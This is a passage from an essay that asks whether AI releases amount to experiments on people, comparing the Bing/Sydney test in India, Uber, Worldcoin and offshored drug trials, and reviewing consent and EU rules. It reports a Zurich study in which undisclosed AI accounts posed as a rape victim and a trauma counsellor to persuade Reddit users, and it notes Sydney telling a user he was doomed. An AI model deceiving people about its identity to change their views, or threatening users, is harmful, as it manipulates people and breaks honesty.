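Uber's move to Arizona is the clearest example of a company leaving a strict place for a lax one. In December 2016 it began carrying passengers in self-driving cars in San Francisco without the permit that California required. Permit holders had to report crashes and the times when a human driver took over. Uber argued that it didn't need a permit because a person sat behind the wheel of every car. California's motor vehicle department disagreed and revoked the registrations of 16 cars. The next day Uber loaded them onto trucks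 bound for Arizona. Arizona required neither a special permit nor such reports, and its governor, Doug Ducey, publicly contrasted its "wide open roads" with California's bureaucracy.

On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, reported in November 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber's engineers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk. They had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking, to prevent false alarms, and had disabled the car maker's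 own emergency braking while the computer was driving. The woman at the wheel was looking at her phone. A few months earlier, Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate safety culture and the Arizona transport department's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. It recommended that Arizona require companies to apply before testing and to include a plan for keeping operators attentive. No investigator has found that weak oversight contributed to a death in the Sydney case.

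The report does not prove that California would have prevented the crash. California did not inspect Uber's software, and Uber obtained a permit there in March 2017, less than three months after leaving. The company could have run much the same tests in San Francisco if it had accepted the paperwork and the public reports. Unlike Gupta, Herzberg was not a user, and she could have avoided the test only by staying off the road.

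Cambridge Analytica, a British consultancy that profiled voters for political campaigns, is a more doubtful case. Mohamed and colleagues write that it developed and tested its tools in Nigeria's 2015 election and Kenya's 2017 election, planning to use them later in the United States and Britain. They say it chose these countries partly because their data protection laws were weaker than Britain's. They also report that researchers later found its systems had interfered in the elections and worked against social cohesion.

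The laws were certainly weak, since Kenya didn't pass its first data protection act until 2019, and Nigeria until 2023. The consultancy's motive is harder to establish, and Mohamed and colleagues cite no document or witness for it. The consultancy had clients in both countries who wanted to win an election, so it had a reason to be there whatever the law required.

The dates also weaken the claim that Nigeria and Kenya were testing grounds. Cambridge Analytica obtained Facebook data on tens of millions of people, most of them Americans, in 2014 and worked on that year's congressional elections. Nigerians voted in March 2015. Kenyans voted in 2017, nine months after Donald Trump, another client, won the presidency, so the Kenyan campaign cannot have been a rehearsal for his. The consultancy's parent company had worked in Kenya in 2013, and that experience may have shaped what it sold later.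 The UK's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that she had found no involvement by Cambridge Analytica in the Brexit referendum beyond some initial enquiries. At least some of the methods seem to have been tested on Americans before they were used on Nigerians and Kenyans.

In August 2023, Kenya suspended sign-ups for Worldcoin, a project that offers people cryptocurrency in return for an iris scan, which lets them prove online that they are human. Altman co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity. About 350,000 Kenyans had enrolled by then, many of them for tokens worth around $50. Kenya's weakness was mostly in enforcement. It already had a data protection law, and its data protection commissioner had told the company in May to stop collecting the scans, but the company continued until the interior ministry intervened in August.

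The High Court ruled on May 5, 2025, in a case brought by the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan group that litigates constitutional issues. The ruling came 21 months after the suspension. Justice Roselyne Aburili held that the company had collected the scans without adequately assessing the risks to people's data, and that offering them cryptocurrency had undermined their consent. She gave the company seven days to delete the data under the commissioner's supervision. The remedy was unusually firm, but deleting the scans cannot undo whatever the company had already learned from them.

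Worldcoin probably learned a good deal from its field tests. Eileen Guo and Adi Renaldi reported in MIT Technology Review in 2022 that the company was using data from them to train its algorithms. They interviewed participants in Kenya, Indonesia, Sudan and Ghana, but also in Chile and Norway. After its official launch in July 2023, the project also operated in Germany and Spain, though Spain's data protection authority ordered it to stop there in March 2024. Americans could not get the project's tokens until May 2025.

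### The "beta-testing" argument

Beta-testing means trying an early version of software on real users. Mohamed and colleagues treat some of it as "algorithmic exploitation", in which companies take unfair advantage of people, often already marginalised ones. Doctors and scientists tried out new methods in Britain's colonies, and American doctors experimented on enslaved women in the nineteenth century and on Black men at Tuskegee in the twentieth. They argue that companies that test software on people with few legal protections are continuing this pattern. The danger is greater when a company enters a market whose society it barely understands, because it will not foresee what could go wrong or know who should be held responsible.

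For any particular release, one can check the argument's claims that the company chose the place because its rules were weak and that people elsewhere got the benefit.

| Case | Did the company choose the place for its weak rules? | Did the results flow elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
| Sydney in India | No evidence that it did | Partly. Microsoft says the tests informed the new Bing, but it missed at least one warning |
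| Uber in Arizona | Largely yes | Yes. Uber was developing cars for use in many cities |
| Cambridge Analytica in Nigeria and Kenya | Alleged, without direct evidence | Doubtful, given the order of the campaigns |
| Worldcoin in Kenya | Unclear. It also operated in countries with strict rules | Probably. Early scans helped train a system for worldwide use |

Uber is the only one of the four companies with a well-documented move to escape regulation, and it moved from one American state to another. Colonial history doesn't seem necessary to explain that decision, since Arizona was never a colony of California and its government invited the cars in. The simpler explanation is that Uber found a California rule inconvenient and went where it didn't have to follow one. Colonial history may still help to explain why some countries have weak regulators today.

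Mohamed and colleagues give two more examples from inside rich countries. The data company Palantir tried out predictive policing in New Orleans without public approval, which disproportionately affected African Americans. New Zealand's government used algorithms to guide child welfare interventions and initially targeted Māori families. Both countries had functioning courts and regulators, but the people subjected to these tests had little say over what the authorities did to them. This suggests that looking only at national laws would miss some of the people most exposed to an early system.

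The benefits were also shared more evenly than in the worst drug trials. If Uber's cars had worked, people in Arizona would have been among the first to ride in them. Indians could use the finished Bing chatbot, whereas participants in some offshored trials could never have afforded the drug. Microsoft's release was unfair more in its timing, because people in India used the faulty version first and Microsoft fixed it only after Americans had complained.

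Mohamed and colleagues also use the term "ethics shirking" for doing no more to protect people than the law demands, and it fits Sydney better than "ethics dumping". To accuse a company of dumping, a critic usually has to show why it chose a particular country, and companies rarely write that down. Shirking is easier to establish because the critic only has to compare what the company did with what it could reasonably have done. Microsoft could have waited for the safety board and told its support staff what Sydney was, though Indian law didn't require it to do either.

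All four cases are famous because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often companies try out AI systems where the rules are loose. Any such list would miss a quiet test that harmed nobody, or one that harmed people who did not know where to complain.

Mohamed and colleagues also ask why Cambridge Analytica's conduct drew international attention only after it had affected Western democracies. The same kind of question applies to Sydney. Gupta's complaint produced no visible change in the 76 days before the launch, while Microsoft limited the chats one day after Roose's column appeared. This was partly because many people were publishing alarming transcripts by mid-February, and two or three forum posts are easy to overlook. But Roose could also put his questions directly to Microsoft's chief technology officer, whereas Gupta got a support representative who did not know the test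 existed.

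## When does a release count as an experiment on people?

Microsoft described its trial of Sydney in India as a test, but US rules on human research would almost certainly not have covered it, even if Microsoft had run it in the United States. Whether those rules apply depends mainly on who pays for a study, what product it concerns and what the people running it hope to learn. The rules don't cover most AI releases, however risky they are.

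### The American rules

The Common Rule, the main US rule on research with people, applies to research that a federal department or agency conducts or supports, according to the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2018). The rule defines research as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". The Food and Drug Administration's definition, according to Marshall University's guidance for its researchers, covers any experiment that involves human subjects and a "test article", such as a new drug or medical device. The FDA's rules apply whoever funds the experiment, including a drug company.

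A chatbot launch usually falls outside both definitions. The developer pays for it privately, and a general-purpose chatbot is not a drug and is not normally a medical device. The developer can also argue that it only wants to improve its own product, not to seek general knowledge.

Facebook's study of "emotional contagion" shows how much depends on who runs an experiment. For one week in January 2012, the company altered the news feeds of 689,003 people without telling them. Some saw fewer of their friends' positive posts and others saw fewer negative ones. Each post of the targeted kind had a 10 to 90 per cent chance of being left out each time the person loaded the feed, while control groups lost a similar share of posts at random. Adam Kramer of Facebook and Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock of Cornell University reported in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion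 through social networks* (2014) that people's own posts shifted towards the mood of what they saw. The effect was tiny. People who saw fewer positive posts used about one fewer positive word in every thousand they wrote.

The three researchers treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Cornell's ethics committee decided that the project fell outside its programme because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. The journal that published the study requires researchers to follow the Common Rule, so its editor, Verma, had to explain why it had accepted the paper. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* (2014), he wrote that Facebook, as a private company, was not obliged to follow the rule, but he was concerned that it might not have respected the rule's principles on consent and the chance to opt out. If Cornell had run the same experiment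 with federal money, its committee would have had to review it.

### The Zurich experiment

University rules can also fail, as an experiment linked to the University of Zurich showed. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI accounts to comment on 1,061 posts in r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where nearly four million members post opinions and invite others to argue against them. They did not tell anyone that a machine had written the comments. They randomly assigned each post one of three kinds of reply. The first came from a language model that saw only the post. The second came from a model that also received another model's guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, based on earlier messages. The third came from a model trained on replies that had changed people's minds before.

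Forum members award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' preliminary write-up, reports that personalised replies earned a delta 18 per cent of the time and generic ones 17 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for human commenters. These figures are less reliable than they look because the researchers excluded posts that were later deleted, which made up more than half of the total.

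In an experiment described in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), researchers posted AI-generated comments from accounts that posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. The forum's rules banned AI-generated comments. The researchers apologised for breaking the ban but argued that the topic's importance justified it and that disclosure would have made the study unworkable. They had checked every comment by hand for harmful content.

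Unlike Facebook, the researchers behind the Reddit study had gone to an ethics committee. The committee called the plan "exceptionally challenging" and recommended informing participants "as much as possible" and obeying Reddit's rules, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* noted that this advice was not legally binding. The researchers wrote that the committee had approved the study. The university later said that the lead researcher had left before the study began and that the researchers were responsible for it. The researchers decided not to publish the results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

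In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, explained that an ethics committee can sometimes allow research without consent. The risk should be no greater than in daily life, no other method should be able to answer the question, and the knowledge should be worth the intrusion. Afterwards, the researchers must tell participants what happened and let them withdraw their data. For the Reddit study, Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission. She thought the fake trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, though she admitted that she might not have foreseen it.

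OpenAI had studied AI persuasion with a downloaded copy of the same forum, so its models never argued with unsuspecting members. This was safer, but it could not show how people would respond to the bots in a live discussion. If an American company ran the Zurich experiment on its own platform with its own money, the Common Rule would not require an ethics committee to review it.

Mollen (2024), in *Towards a research ethics of real-world experimentation with emerging technology*, considers four possible reasons to treat company research differently from university research: it might be less harmful, take place in different conditions, have different aims or involve people with different professional duties. He rejects the first three because studies of each kind vary as much among themselves as the two kinds differ from each other, and he finds the fourth inconclusive. He also warns of "research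 ethics regulatory arbitrage", in which the partners in a joint project give the sensitive part to whichever of them has the lightest rules. The division of work between Facebook and Cornell had this effect, though Mollen does not accuse the Cornell researchers of intending it. Sponsors could gain a similar advantage by moving drug trials abroad, whereas Facebook and Cornell were in the same country.

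Mollen acknowledges two weaknesses in his argument. There is little evidence that ethics review reduces harm, and treating companies and universities equally could also mean freeing universities from the rules. He thinks the case for applying the rules to companies is stronger, but leaves most of that argument to others.

### Van de Poel's definition

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015) calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience with it to readily judge its benefits and dangers. Google Glass, a computer worn as spectacles, was experimental, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. A technology can also be familiar in one respect and experimental in another. After more than fifty years of nuclear power, engineers know a lot about running reactors but much less about storing waste for 10,000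 years.

On this view, the release of an experimental technology is a social experiment even if nobody is studying it, because some of the consequences will appear only in use. Van de Poel wants developers to run such experiments deliberately. He took the principles behind medical research ethics and turned them into sixteen conditions, which fall into four groups:

- Avoiding harm. Developers should first exhaust other reasonable ways of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests. They should then expand in deliberate steps, monitor what happens and be willing to change or stop the release. They should also avoid making society so dependent on the technology that it can't easily go back.
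- Doing good. There should be a reasonable prospect of social benefit, and it should be clear who is responsible for monitoring the release and who for stopping it.
- Respecting autonomy. People should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to leave. A body with democratic legitimacy should approve it.
- Justice. Vulnerable people should either stay out of the experiment, get extra protection or gain particularly from the technology. Risks and benefits should be fairly shared, and anyone who suffers irreversible harm should receive compensation.

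Public approval replaces individual consent partly because some technological risks are collective. If everyone had to consent, one resident could block a power station that would benefit a whole region. The information people would need to consent may also not exist yet. The first reason applies better to some AI risks than to others. A model that helps criminals attack hospitals endangers people who never use it, and nobody could ask them all for consent. But a chatbot's developer can easily tell its users that the product is new and what might go wrong.

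Van de Poel presents the conditions as duties that stronger moral reasons can override, and does not want them used as a checklist. The bigger problem is that his definition is so broad that almost every frontier model is experimental in some respect when it comes out, so the label does little to separate a suspicious release from a normal one.

### A working test

The American definition of research is too narrow for AI releases and van de Poel's is too broad, but together they suggest four questions:

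1. Does the release expose people to a serious risk whose size nobody yet knows? This comes from van de Poel.
2. Did the developer plan to collect data on what happens and use it to decide what to do next? This is roughly what "systematic investigation" means. Keeping routine logs would not be enough.
3. Did the developer choose who would go first? Van de Poel's conditions on justice matter most when someone has made that choice.
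4. Will the results be used for people other than the first users? This broadens "generalizable knowledge" to include what a company learns for its own later customers.

If all four answers are yes, the release has the basic structure of a clinical trial, and it is reasonable to expect similar protections. If there is no unknown serious risk, the developer is doing market research. A developer that exposes users to such a risk without planning to collect data may be doing something worse than experimenting on them, because it takes the same chance with them and has no plan to learn from the result.

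An ordinary worldwide launch meets about half of the test. The risk depends on how much the new model differs from the last one and on what the developer found before release. Companies usually plan to monitor use. But if everyone gets the model on the same day, the developer hasn't selected anyone to go first, and the people who run into a fault are also among the first to get the fix. Such a launch is an experiment in van de Poel's sense, but it doesn't closely resemble an offshored trial.

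A pilot in one country can be less of an experiment than a worldwide launch. When OpenAI introduced its cheap ChatGPT Go plan in India, it chose the population, presumably studied who paid, and later sold the plan elsewhere. Those steps satisfy the last three parts of the test, but Indians could already use ChatGPT, so a lower price created little new risk of serious harm. A pilot would be more of an experiment if OpenAI offered Indian teenagers, and nobody else, an AI companion that remembered years of conversation, to find out whether they became dependent on it.

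The Bing test clearly meets the third and fourth parts, since Microsoft picked the markets and used what it learned in a product for Americans. It probably meets the second too, although the company had no reliable way to get complaints to the right people.

The first part is the hardest to judge, and it depends on what Microsoft knew before the Indian test. If the chatbot ran on GPT-4, as Microsoft has reportedly confirmed, the public had no experience with the model, and the joint safety board was supposed to review such a model before its release. By the companies' own standard, then, the risk was serious enough to check, although nobody is known to have come to serious harm and an insult from a chatbot is much less serious than what trial doctors call a serious adverse event. The Bing test therefore probably counts as an experiment on people, though it would still fall outside the Common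 Rule.

### Would it be better to launch everywhere?

A company could reply that a pilot is safer than launching everywhere at once, which would expose far more people to the same unknown risks and give the company less chance to stop in time. Critics who object only to the pilot may therefore push companies towards the more dangerous option.

There is some evidence that people judge experiments more harshly than untested launches. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, ran 16 studies with 5,873 people. In the first, participants read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections. In one version, the director printed a safety checklist on every doctor's badge. In another, he put it on posters, and in a third, he randomly assigned patients to one method or the other. Participants rated the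 appropriateness of the badges at 3.93 on a scale from 1 to 5, the posters at 4.35 and the experiment at 2.74. The pattern was similar for self-driving cars, where 28 per cent objected to the experiment, compared with 12 and 19 per cent for the two policies on their own. Healthcare workers reacted much as the public did.

People's reasons were also inconsistent. In the four experiments whose comments the researchers analysed, 18 per cent of those who read about a trial complained that nobody had asked or told the people affected. Fewer than 1 per cent of those who read about a policy made the same complaint, although the director or doctor hadn't asked anyone in those versions either.

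Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, think much of the effect is a statistical mistake. Suppose 30 per cent of diners can't eat dairy and another 30 per cent can't eat peanuts. A dairy dessert or a peanut dessert would each upset 30 per cent of diners, but an experiment that hands out both at random would upset 60 per cent, even if nobody dislikes experiments. When the researchers reanalysed seven of the nine scenarios, people rated the experiment about the same as whichever policy they liked less (3.48 against 3.44). The second figure is an estimate, because each participant had rated only one option. They thought the other two scenarios, including the one about the checklist, had design flaws.

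Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) responded in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments* that some people object to an experiment while accepting both of the options it compares. In 2023, Mazar and colleagues called this effect "neither generalizable nor robust". Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023) pointed out in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon* that Mazar's team had reproduced the effect in a direct replication of an original study. The effect seems to be real in at least some situations, but nobody has settled how common it is.

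Even if people often object to experiments comparing policies they would otherwise accept, that supports testing but doesn't justify testing without protections. Meyer's participants read about experiments that randomly assigned people to one of two policies, both of which most people accepted. In the Bing test, however, the alternatives were an untried chatbot and no chatbot, and Microsoft decided who got it. Meyer and colleagues also consider it often "perfectly reasonable to insist that we consent" before someone imposes an untested policy on us. If it is inconsistent to demand notice for a test but not for a launch, one solution is to demand notice for both.

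Basic protections needn't make pilots impractical. Microsoft could still have run its test if it had told its Indian users that the chatbot was experimental and sent their complaints to the team that built it. Van de Poel's conditions favour pilots, since he wants developers to expand in steps.

The objection does show a flaw in rules that apply only to releases a company calls tests, because the company could avoid them by launching everywhere. A worldwide launch of an equally untried system needs at least as much monitoring as a pilot, since many more people will be using it by the time anyone notices a fault.

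## Did people in offshored trials give real consent, and do AI users?

In 1996 the American drug company Pfizer tested an experimental antibiotic called Trovan on children with meningitis in Kano, a city in northern Nigeria. Pfizer says the parents agreed, but a panel of Nigerian medical experts later found no record that anyone had told them their children were in an experiment. Most trials keep better records of consent, but many participants still misunderstand what they have signed. AI companies seek much less consent from their users than most trials seek from participants.

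### Trovan in Kano

Nigeria was in its worst recorded meningitis epidemic, which killed almost 12,000 people. According to Pfizer's *Statement of Defence of 1st and 2nd Defendants*, filed after Kano State sued the company, Pfizer proposed a trial of 200 patients at Kano's Infectious Disease Hospital. The company randomly assigned each child to five days of either Trovan, given mostly by mouth, or the established antibiotic ceftriaxone, given mostly by injection. After assignment, staff and families knew which drug each child was getting.

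Pharmafile's *Kano, Nigeria, drug trial* (2011) reported that five children died on Trovan and six on ceftriaxone. Pfizer put survival at 94.4 and 93.8 per cent respectively. These figures don't suggest that Trovan was more dangerous, but each group had only about 100 children, too few to rule out a modest difference. Kano State also accused Pfizer of giving too little ceftriaxone to make Trovan look better. Pfizer had cut the later doses to a third of the first because the injections hurt. It replied that the smaller dose was still far more than enough to kill the bacteria.

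Pfizer says that local nurses explained the study to parents in Hausa, obtained their oral consent and told them they could choose treatment by the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) at the same hospital instead. MSF has called the trial medically unethical. The Nigerian panel's report stayed confidential for five years, until the Washington Post obtained a copy. According to the Post's article, reprinted by Deseret News as *Panel faults Pfizer in 1996 Nigerian drug trial*, the panel called the trial a "clear case of exploitation of the ignorant". Without signed forms, an outsider can't easily tell which account is right. Even if the nurses said everything Pfizer claims, a parent whose child might die within days was in a poor position to distinguish research from treatment.

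The facts about the ethics approval are clearer. Pfizer defended the trial with a letter of approval dated March 28, 1996, purportedly from the hospital's ethics committee. Abdulhamid Isa Dutse, the Nigerian doctor Pfizer had named as principal investigator, admitted writing the letter after the trial and backdating it. The hospital had no ethics committee in March 1996. Pfizer had also sent the letter to the FDA, which requires companies seeking its approval to show that an ethics committee reviewed any foreign trial in advance. Pfizer said it regretted the letter and had believed at the time that the trial followed proper procedure.

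In court, Pfizer argued that Nigerian law had not required an ethics committee's approval. Pfizer also said that Nigeria's drug agency had given permission on the day the agency received the protocol. The agency's former director told the panel that the agency had not known about the experiment.

Studies outside Kano have also lacked an ethics committee. *Challenges of international oncology trial collaboration* (Tang, Joensuu and colleagues, 2019) cites a survey of 670 researchers in developing countries, 25 per cent of whom said that no ethics board or health ministry had reviewed their studies.

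Pfizer had told the Nigerian authorities that the epidemic was "an important opportunity" to demonstrate Trovan and speed its development worldwide. The FDA never approved the drug for American children. It approved adult use in 1997 but severely restricted it two years later, after reports of liver damage and deaths.

Kano State sued in 2007 and demanded $2.75 billion, according to JURIST's *Pfizer finalizes settlement with Nigeria state in drug testing lawsuit* (2009). It alleged that the trial had killed 11 children and disabled 181, but the 11 deaths include the six children given ceftriaxone, and meningitis itself can cause deafness, paralysis and brain damage. In the 2009 settlement, Pfizer admitted no wrongdoing but agreed to provide up to $35 million for participants, $30 million for health projects and $10 million for the state's legal costs. The same year, a US appeals court held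 that international law forbids medical experiments without informed consent. The law firm Weil (2009) thought any company doing business abroad should note the decision. Pfizer settled the families' American lawsuit in 2011 and began paying compensation that August, 15 years after the trial.

### The HPV vaccine projects

In 2009 and 2010, PATH, an American non-profit health organisation, ran a vaccination project in the Indian districts of Khammam, in Andhra Pradesh, and Vadodara, in Gujarat. Nearly 25,000 girls aged 10 to 14 received at least one dose of a vaccine against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. The Gates Foundation paid for the project, and the manufacturers, Merck and GSK, donated the vaccines. India had already licensed both vaccines, and PATH wanted to help officials decide whether to add HPV vaccination to the public programme. The project was therefore not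 strictly an offshored trial, although an Indian parliamentary committee pointed out that the manufacturers stood to gain.

The government suspended the project after newspapers reported that some of the girls had died. A government inquiry found that the seven deaths were most probably unrelated to the vaccines. Two girls had swallowed insecticide, for example, and one had drowned. The inquiry was more critical of how PATH and the state governments had obtained consent. The Government of India's *Final Report of the Committee appointed by the Govt. of India* (2011) states that hostel wardens or headmasters signed 2,763 of the 14,254 consent forms in Andhra Pradesh, or 19 per cent. A state official had authorised them to sign for the girls, many of whom boarded at schools far from home. The inquiry doubted that this was legal, because a research vaccination, unlike treatment in a medical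 emergency, can wait until a parent consents.

In Gujarat, the ethics committee required parents to sign in front of a government employee. Guardians other than parents signed only 5 per cent of the forms there. But 37 per cent of the forms carried a parent's thumbprint instead of a signature, which suggests that many parents could not read what they were agreeing to.

The Parliamentary Standing Committee on Health and Family Welfare's *Alleged Irregularities in the Conduct of Studies using Human Papilloma Virus (HPV)* (2013) also reported that 69 of 100 sampled forms from Andhra Pradesh lacked a witness's signature. On some forms, the parent's signature was dated after the vaccination. The committee found a "gross violation" of consent, whereas the inquiry had found "no major violation of any ethical norm". The committee also accused the inquiry of bias, because one inquiry member's hospital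 department was running a Merck-sponsored trial. But the committee and the inquiry relied on largely the same expert reports, so they disagreed more about how serious the faults were than about what had happened. PATH denied any violations, according to The Hindu.

This project had more review than the Trovan trial. Ethics committees in both states, a national screening committee and an American ethics board had all approved it. But the Andhra Pradesh protocol did not mention that wardens would sign the consent forms, so the reviewers had approved a better consent procedure than the one used with the girls.

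Parents could also easily have mistaken the research for a routine service. State health workers gave the injections, and publicity material carried the logo of a national health programme. The form described the vaccine as free, when three doses would otherwise have cost parents about 9,000 rupees. The inquiry thought this might be a "covert inducement". It did not accept PATH's argument that the project wasn't a clinical trial, and held that it was research on people "by whatever name you call it".

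### What ordinary participants understand

Neither case shows how well participants in ordinary trials understand what they have agreed to. Mandava, Pace, Campbell and colleagues (2012) reviewed 47 studies of consent in richer and poorer countries. In both, understanding varied a lot, and participants found randomisation and placebos harder to grasp than other parts of a trial. The clearest difference was that people in developing countries were less likely to say they could refuse or withdraw, and more likely to worry about the consequences of doing so.

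*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2015) pooled 103 studies and found that understanding had not improved in 30 years. About 76 per cent of participants understood that they could withdraw at any time, and 75 per cent that taking part was voluntary. About 67 per cent understood the risks and side effects, but only 55 per cent could name at least one risk. Only 52 per cent understood randomisation, in which chance rather than a doctor's judgement decides who gets which treatment. These averages are rough, because the studies asked different questions of very different patients.

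Newer reviews are no more encouraging. *The reality of informed consent* (Pietrzykowski and Smilowska, 2021) found that most patients understood that they could refuse or leave, but only a small minority understood randomisation, placebos or the risks. *Clinical Trial Ethical Challenges in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Ooi, Ooi and colleagues, 2025) found that consent was the ethical problem mentioned most in eight reviews of trials in poorer countries. Ooi and colleagues rated their confidence in half of those reviews as critically low, and the problem researchers mention most isn't necessarily the most common.

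The best evidence on where participants' understanding differs comes from trials of one hookworm vaccine in Brazil and the United States. Diemert and colleagues (2017), in *A Comparison of the Quality of Informed Consent for Clinical Trials*, gave the same questionnaire to 105 participants at three sites. Participants correctly answered 59 per cent of the questions about the trial in Washington, DC, 65 per cent in Belo Horizonte, a large Brazilian city, and 46 per cent in Americaninhas, a poor rural town in Brazil. The largest gap was between the two Brazilian sites. About 40 per cent of participants in the two cities had doubts about joining, compared with almost nobody in Americaninhas. The samples were small, with only 18 people in Belo Horizonte, but the results support the researchers' view, quoted by Medical Xpress (2017), that sorting countries into "developed" and "developing" is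 too crude a way to decide who is vulnerable.

Lack of schooling only partly explains poor consent. In *What Clinical Pharmacology Means To Us*, members of an Indian hospital department recall that even educated people largely failed to understand "placebo" and "randomisation" after written and spoken explanations. Other patients left the choice to the doctor, in words that meant "Whatever you decide is fine with us." *Evaluation of the quality of informed consent in a vaccine field trial* found that consent in a South African trial was better among more educated participants, and also when more experienced staff obtained it, which is something sponsors can influence.

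People may also understand a trial but feel they have little choice about joining. González-Saldivar, Rodríguez-Gutiérrez and colleagues surveyed 604 people in Mexico who had joined drug companies' trials (*Participants’ awareness of ethical compliance, safety and protection during participation*, 2019). About 37 per cent said they had joined because it was the best way to get medical care, and another 4 per cent because they had no other way to get it. Nearly all were satisfied, though the survey left out anyone who had quit before the sixth visit. About 90 per cent said they had read the whole consent form, which is encouraging but is weak evidence that they understood it.

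### Terms of service as consent

In the Mexican survey, 43 per cent of participants said a doctor had spent more than half an hour explaining the trial to them. A new chatbot user typically gets a link to the terms of service. Some companies also label the product experimental, as Google did when it launched its Bard chatbot in 2023. Others offer a preview that people have to request or switch on.

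*Why ‘understanding’ of research may not be necessary for ethical emergency research* lists the usual requirements of valid consent as disclosure, comprehension, capacity, voluntariness and a decision to take part. The table compares them with common practice in AI.

| Requirement | Terms of service | "Experimental" label | Opt-in preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Long, and mostly about legal rights | A short warning, usually about mistakes | Often explains what is new |
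| Comprehension | Nobody checks | Nobody checks, but the message is simple | Nobody checks |
| Capacity | Users usually have to confirm their age | No separate check | Sometimes open only to adults |
| Voluntariness | Users accept everything or go without | Depends on whether they can turn the feature off | Good, if the ordinary product stays available |
| Decision | A click when opening an account | None | A separate choice |

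Comprehension is the weakest part of consent through terms of service, mainly because hardly anyone reads them. Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 American students to join a fictitious social network whose terms required them to hand over their first-born child, and about 98 per cent didn't notice the requirement. By contrast, even clinical trial participants who can't explain randomisation have usually heard that there is a trial.

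A label is easier to understand but discloses little. "This chatbot may make mistakes" would not have prepared anyone in India for Sydney, which told a user that he was doomed. Microsoft couldn't have described a fault it had not yet found, but it could have warned users that long conversations were largely untested.

Checks on users' capacity to consent are weak. OpenAI's terms require users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but a child can click through them alone. When a school or an employer buys an AI system, someone in authority accepts the terms for everyone else, much as the wardens did in Andhra Pradesh. A pupil can then be required to use an AI tutor for homework without having consented.

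AI users are often freer to refuse than patients are. Someone who dislikes a chatbot can close it, whereas the parents in Kano had a dying child and few alternatives. This difference shrinks as people come to depend on a product. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT with GPT-5, and many users complained that they had lost something they relied on. OpenAI soon restored GPT-4o, but only for paying customers. Until then, anyone who didn't want to try the new model had to leave ChatGPT, and users on the free plan still had to for a while afterwards.

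Users may also be unable to withdraw completely. Deleting an account stops future use, but a company can't easily remove what a model has already learned from someone's conversations. Similarly, a patient in a drug trial can stop taking the drug but can't undo the effects it has already had.

The opt-in preview comes closest of the three arrangements to informed consent. It falls short because nobody checks whether the user has understood, and the company alone decides what to disclose.

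### People who never used the system

Even perfect consent from users wouldn't cover the other people an AI system affects. Elaine Herzberg had no contract with Uber when its self-driving car hit her in Arizona. A criminal who clones a woman's voice to trick her father out of his savings has accepted the AI company's terms, but the woman and her father haven't. A job applicant rejected by a hiring tool may never find out that the employer used one.

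Individual consent can't solve this. A developer can't know in advance which strangers a model will affect, and asking everyone would let one person block a release, like the resident who blocks a power station in van de Poel's example. A user can't consent for a stranger either, because people can accept risks only for themselves and, within limits, for their children.

Drug trials mostly avoid putting outsiders at risk without their consent, because a drug mainly affects the person who takes it. When an experiment affects a whole community, as a change to its water supply would, an ethics committee or public authority has to decide whether the risk is acceptable. Releasing an AI model whose misuse can harm strangers is more like changing the water supply than testing a drug.

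### The EU's rules on real-world testing

The EU's AI Act has consent rules close to those of a trial. Articles 60 and 61 cover tests of high-risk AI systems "in real world conditions" before a company puts them on the market. As passed in 2024, the articles apply to uses listed in the Act's third annex, such as hiring, education, credit scoring, policing and border control. Separate rules cover AI in medical devices. The list doesn't include general-purpose chatbots, but it would cover a hiring tool built on one.

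Under Article 60, the company must send a testing plan to the market surveillance authority of the country where it will test, and wait for approval. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may treat the plan as approved, unless national law doesn't allow this. A test may last six months, and the company can extend it by another six. The company must protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability, and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. It must report any serious incident and either fix the problem at once or suspend the test, and inspectors may arrive unannounced.

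Article 61 requires the company to get people's consent before the test. The company must first explain the test's purpose, conditions and expected length in clear language, and tell people how to have a decision reversed. They may refuse or leave at any time without giving a reason or suffering any disadvantage, and those who leave can have their personal data deleted. The company must date and document the consent and give each participant a copy. Consent isn't required for police work where asking for it would make the test impossible, provided that the test doesn't harm the people involved and their data are deleted afterwards.

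If a company used these rules in good faith, its participants would have many of the protections of a drug trial. But the rules have three large gaps:

- They cover tests before a product goes on the market. A company that simply launches its product, even an unfinished one, doesn't need anyone's consent under Article 61.
- They leave out most frontier models, as general-purpose systems.
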